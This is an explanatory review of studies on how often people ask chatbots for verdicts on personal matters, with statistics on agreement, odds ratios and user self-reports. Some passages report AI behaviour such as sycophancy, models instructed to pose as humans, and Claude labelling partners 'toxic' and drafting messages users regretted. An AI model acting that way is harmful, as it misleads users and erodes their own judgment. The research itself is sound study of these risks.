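| Judging | Evaluator: "Was I unfair to him?" | Deliberator: "How might other people see this?" |
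| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I keep my promise?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write him an apology." | Editor: "Here is my apology. Make it warmer." |

The oracle category is broader than these examples suggest. It includes requests that few people would worry about, such as asking why one keeps procrastinating or asking for a plan for the evening. The researchers were more cautious in leaving out messages in which users only describe a situation or say how they feel, even though some of those users probably hope for a judgment. They also counted ghost-writing only when the text was personal, which includes love letters but excludes business emails.

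Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned each message to one of the eight roles or to none of them. To check its work, two expert annotators independently labelled 219 messages. One agreed with Gemini on 72% of them and the other on 74%. Guessing at random among nine options would give about 11%. A statistic called kappa allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

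Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The lower agreement rate, 0.72, gives (0.72 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) = 0.69. The researchers report values of at least 0.67, and the value between annotators was also 0.67. Gemini was therefore about as reliable as a person, but people disagree about more than a quarter of these messages. Some of the disagreements were probably between two roles on the same side of the table, such as interpreter and evaluator, which would not change the overall share of requests for a verdict.

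Gemini rarely missed a relevant message. One annotator read 100 messages that Gemini had assigned to no role and found that 98 of them did not fit any role.

### Requests in public chat records

Cheng and colleagues applied the classifier to two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT models from April 2023 to May 2024. The researchers kept 60,376 English messages that seemed to have a personal or subjective element, and 18% of these fitted one of the eight roles. ThoughtTrace contains 8,526 messages that 1,058 people sent in 2026, and 38% of the messages fitted a role. Most of the rest were about things like coding, facts and creative writing.

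The table shows how often people wanted a verdict when their message did fit a role.

| Task | WildChat | ThoughtTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people, or judging | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Choosing what to do | 44% | 45% |
| Expressing oneself | 56% | 52% |

The figure of over 90% probably reflects, in part, how people normally talk. Someone who wants to think through a quarrel usually asks a friend "Was I unfair?" rather than which considerations matter, and the friend may take the question as an invitation to discuss what happened. Nobody has applied the same classifier to conversations between friends, so it is unclear whether people ask chatbots for verdicts more often than they ask friends.

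Questions about what to do are different, because "What are my options?" is as natural to ask as "What should I do?" In these questions, people asked for options slightly more often than for a decision.

In WildChat, the overall share of requests for a verdict did not change significantly over the 14 months. Within personal questions, the interpreter and evaluator roles became more common and the strategist role became less common. The rise in requests for judgments is the weakest of these results. It was barely significant (p = 0.04), and was no longer significant when the researchers weighted users equally to keep a few prolific ones from dominating. Testing eight independent roles at the 5% level would give about a one-in-three chance of at least one "significant" trend even if nothing had changed.

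In ThoughtTrace, men asked for verdicts more often than women did, and people aged 34 or under asked more often than older people. People who used AI at least weekly also asked more often than those who used it less. Education made no significant difference.

### Donated chat histories

WildChat over-represents heavy users, and people may behave differently when they know others will read their messages. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a tool that let people upload their own ChatGPT or Claude histories for analysis and then share only the labels and usage statistics. Fifty-two Americans shared data on 140,834 messages they had sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

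Among the donors' personal questions, the odds that a message asked for a verdict rose by a factor of 1.40 a year (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.63). This is an odds ratio. The odds of something are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Suppose a donor's messages looked like this:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Personal questions that ask for a verdict | 20 | 42 |
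| Other personal questions | 20 | 30 |
| All other messages | 160 | 328 |
| Verdict requests as a share of personal questions | 50% | 58% |
| Verdict requests as a share of all messages | 10% | 10.5% |

The odds are 20/20 = 1 in the first year and 42/30 = 1.4 in the second, so the odds ratio is 1.4. The share of personal questions that ask for a verdict rises by only eight percentage points. Readers can easily misread an odds ratio of 1.4 as a 40% increase in the share, which would have taken it to 70%.

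Donors sent about twice as many messages each year, and 2.27 times as many requests for a verdict. As a share of all their messages, these requests did not change significantly (odds ratio 1.09, p = 0.24), partly because people asked for ghost-writing much less often. When the researchers left out both writing roles, requests for a verdict rose as a share of all messages (odds ratio 1.30).

The analysis compares each donor with themselves over time, so the rise can't be due to different kinds of people taking up chatbots later. But the chatbots also changed, and people will ask a model about a partner's text message more often if it gets better at interpreting them, even if their own way of thinking stays the same. The donors were also unusual, since only 139 of the 932 people who began the first survey met the researchers' requirements, which included regular use of ChatGPT or Claude for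 personal matters. Of those 139, 52 completed the study.

### What donors thought they were asking for

Before seeing any results, donors said which roles they had used over the previous six months and ranked them. Only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most common role, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing among the eight roles. Their mistakes mostly made them look more independent than they were. Across the group, decision-maker ranked first in the records but third in the self-reports, while deliberator ranked second to last in the records but second in the self-reports.

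When a verdict role was among a donor's three most common roles, the donor left it out or ranked it near the bottom 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other roles.

People are poor at estimating how they use technology, and some donors may not have wanted to admit, to a researcher or to themselves, how often they let a chatbot decide. The donors' reports and the classifier may also have differed in what counted as asking ChatGPT to judge or decide. A woman who asks "Was I unfair?" to prompt her own thinking could honestly report that she uses ChatGPT to work things out. The classifier would label the same message a request for a verdict, because it has only her words as evidence. However, 92% of donors agreed afterwards that the report reflected how they use AI.

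Many donors were surprised, and some disliked what they saw. One "felt a little gross" after learning that requests to be told what to do outnumbered requests for help in thinking. When asked for one change they would make, 19 of the 52 donors said they would ask for verdicts less often. Seven wanted to use AI more, and six planned no change. Twenty-three donors thought their overall AI use was more than they would like, and 25 thought it was about right.

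Some of the discomfort may have come from the report's labels for the two kinds of request, "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", since few people would be proud of making the first kind. The researchers also did not check whether anyone's habits changed.

Some donors suggested why they ask for verdicts. One blamed self-doubt and a fear of saying the wrong thing. Another asked AI to decide mainly when under stress, and went back to working things out alone once life was normal. These accounts fit Ikeda's finding that ChatGPT's advice had more influence on people who struggle with decisions. If these donors are typical, people ask for verdicts most often when stress or self-doubt makes them less able to judge the answers.

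### Who or what they think they are talking to

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether people ask for verdicts because they believe they are talking to a machine. In August 2026, 520 Americans each talked with a conversation partner about a personal decision they were unsure about, involving either their relationships or their work. Half the partners were labeled as an AI and half as another participant, but all were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models labeled as human were instructed to act like a person and replied after realistic delays.

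People who thought they were talking to an AI asked for a verdict in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for people who thought they were talking to a person. In the first group, 65% asked for a verdict at least once, compared with 51% in the second.

This may still be consistent with the evidence that people trust human moral advisers more than artificial ones. The supposed human here was a stranger taking part in the same online study, not an expert or a friend, and people may have thought it odd or rude to ask a stranger to decide whether they should change jobs. A chatbot can't be embarrassed or burdened by the question, so people may ask it for a verdict even if they don't much respect its judgment.

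The replies differed as well as the label, because a model imitating a person writes differently. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked at each participant's second message, which followed a single reply. The gap remained, at 16.9% against 7.9%, though even one reply could have influenced what people asked next.

Among those with the AI label, people who had earlier described AI with a warmer metaphor were more likely to ask for a verdict, with 55% higher odds for each standard deviation of warmth. This is only a correlation, and people may think of AI warmly because it has answered their personal questions before.

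The chatbot's behaviour may also affect how often people ask for a verdict. The researchers analysed 95,405 messages from a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot, one that challenged them, or a balanced one. Requests for a verdict made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one, so flattery is not needed to raise the rate. Perhaps any chatbot that takes a firm line leads people to ask it for more verdicts. There was also no sign that the gap between the sycophantic and balanced chatbots grew over the three weeks, as would be expected if sycophancy gradually made people more dependent on a chatbot's judgment.

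### Conversations that may weaken users' judgment

A single request for a verdict is weak evidence of whether someone is handing over their judgment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in whole conversations. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The team used Claude models to screen and rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

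They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which takes three forms:

- A conversation may distort a user's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming that her colleagues are spying on her.
- It may distort her value judgments, if she lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong, or what sort of person her partner is.
- It may distort her actions, if she lets the chatbot choose what to do or write messages that ought to express her own values.

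The raters scored each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each form. A conversation is mild if the user occasionally asks what Claude thinks about a moral question but still makes her own judgment. It is moderate if she asks regularly and treats Claude as the arbiter. A severe case might involve a user who trusts no ethical guidance except Claude's.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common form, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two forms were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any form was much more common when people discussed personal matters. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of conversations, which keeps the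 overall rate low.

In the worst conversations about relationships, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Users asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "does he love me", sometimes over more than 100 exchanges, and rarely objected to the answers. Others had Claude write their romantic messages in full and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them.

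These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale ("none", "mild", "moderate" and "severe"), because a rater that called everything "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives a broad view rather than precise estimates.

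The definition is also open to dispute. The researchers hold that people must discover their values for themselves, so a chatbot that substitutes its own judgment risks disempowering users even when the advice is meant to help. Sliwa's defence of moral testimony is a reason to doubt this, since a couple can sensibly ask a friend what would be fair to both sets of parents. The researchers partly allow for this by treating deference as a risk rather than a harm in itself. But they can't tell from a transcript whether a judgment was correct. Some of the partners Claude called abusive probably were, and a user who left one may have needed someone to say so plainly.

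### Approval and regret

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three forms of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average.

Users gave below-average ratings when a conversation contained signs that they had actually acted or made a judgment against their own values. This is nearly true by definition, because those signs included expressions of regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

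Ratings can't show that users liked the loss of independence itself. Someone may approve of a conversation because Claude was kind to her during a crisis, and the researchers could not see how she would have rated a different reply. Cheng and colleagues tested this more directly by having 198 people compare replies that gave a verdict with replies from small models trained to leave the verdict to the user. People leaned slightly towards verdicts, preferring the reply without one 46% of the time. That lean disappeared when they were asked which reply would better help them develop their own interpretation. They then chose the reply without a verdict 53% of the time, which is not significantly different from half.

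Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year in the conversations that users rated. It rose sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. They may also have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations as models made fewer simple mistakes, which would leave conversations with disempowerment potential as a larger share of those rated.

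### Why asking for a verdict is not following it

A user who asks for a verdict may not get one. In the sycophancy study, most of the models' answers to requests for personal advice took no explicit stance. The laptop seller, for example, might ask whether she should keep her promise and receive a discussion of trust and money with no recommendation.

If the seller does get a verdict from the chatbot, she may use it to find out what she wants. People sometimes toss a coin to decide something and realize from their disappointment that they were hoping for the other side. Cheng and colleagues cite research on this effect and think traditional oracles were most useful in this way. They worry that chatbots' specific, confident answers make this effect less likely, but they did not measure what users did with the answers. The seller might also ask her sister the same question and believe her sister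 instead, or she might have already decided and only want to hear that she was right.

Chat records contain little evidence of what users do after a conversation. In about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations in the December sample (0.018%), Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values because of Claude. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". They found no such signs for value judgments. These figures are probably too low, because users who regret a message have no particular reason to come back and tell the chatbot, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. The figures also don't measure how often people follow advice, since people who follow it and are content leave no sign of regret. Researchers have to ask people later to measure that, as they did in the UK trial.

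People can rely heavily on a chatbot without asking it for a verdict. If the seller asks only for considerations, ChatGPT still determines which ones she sees and in what order. A list with four reasons to take the $300 and one to keep her word could influence her as much as a plain recommendation, and she might be more confident that the decision was her own. The classifier would count her message as a request for help in thinking.
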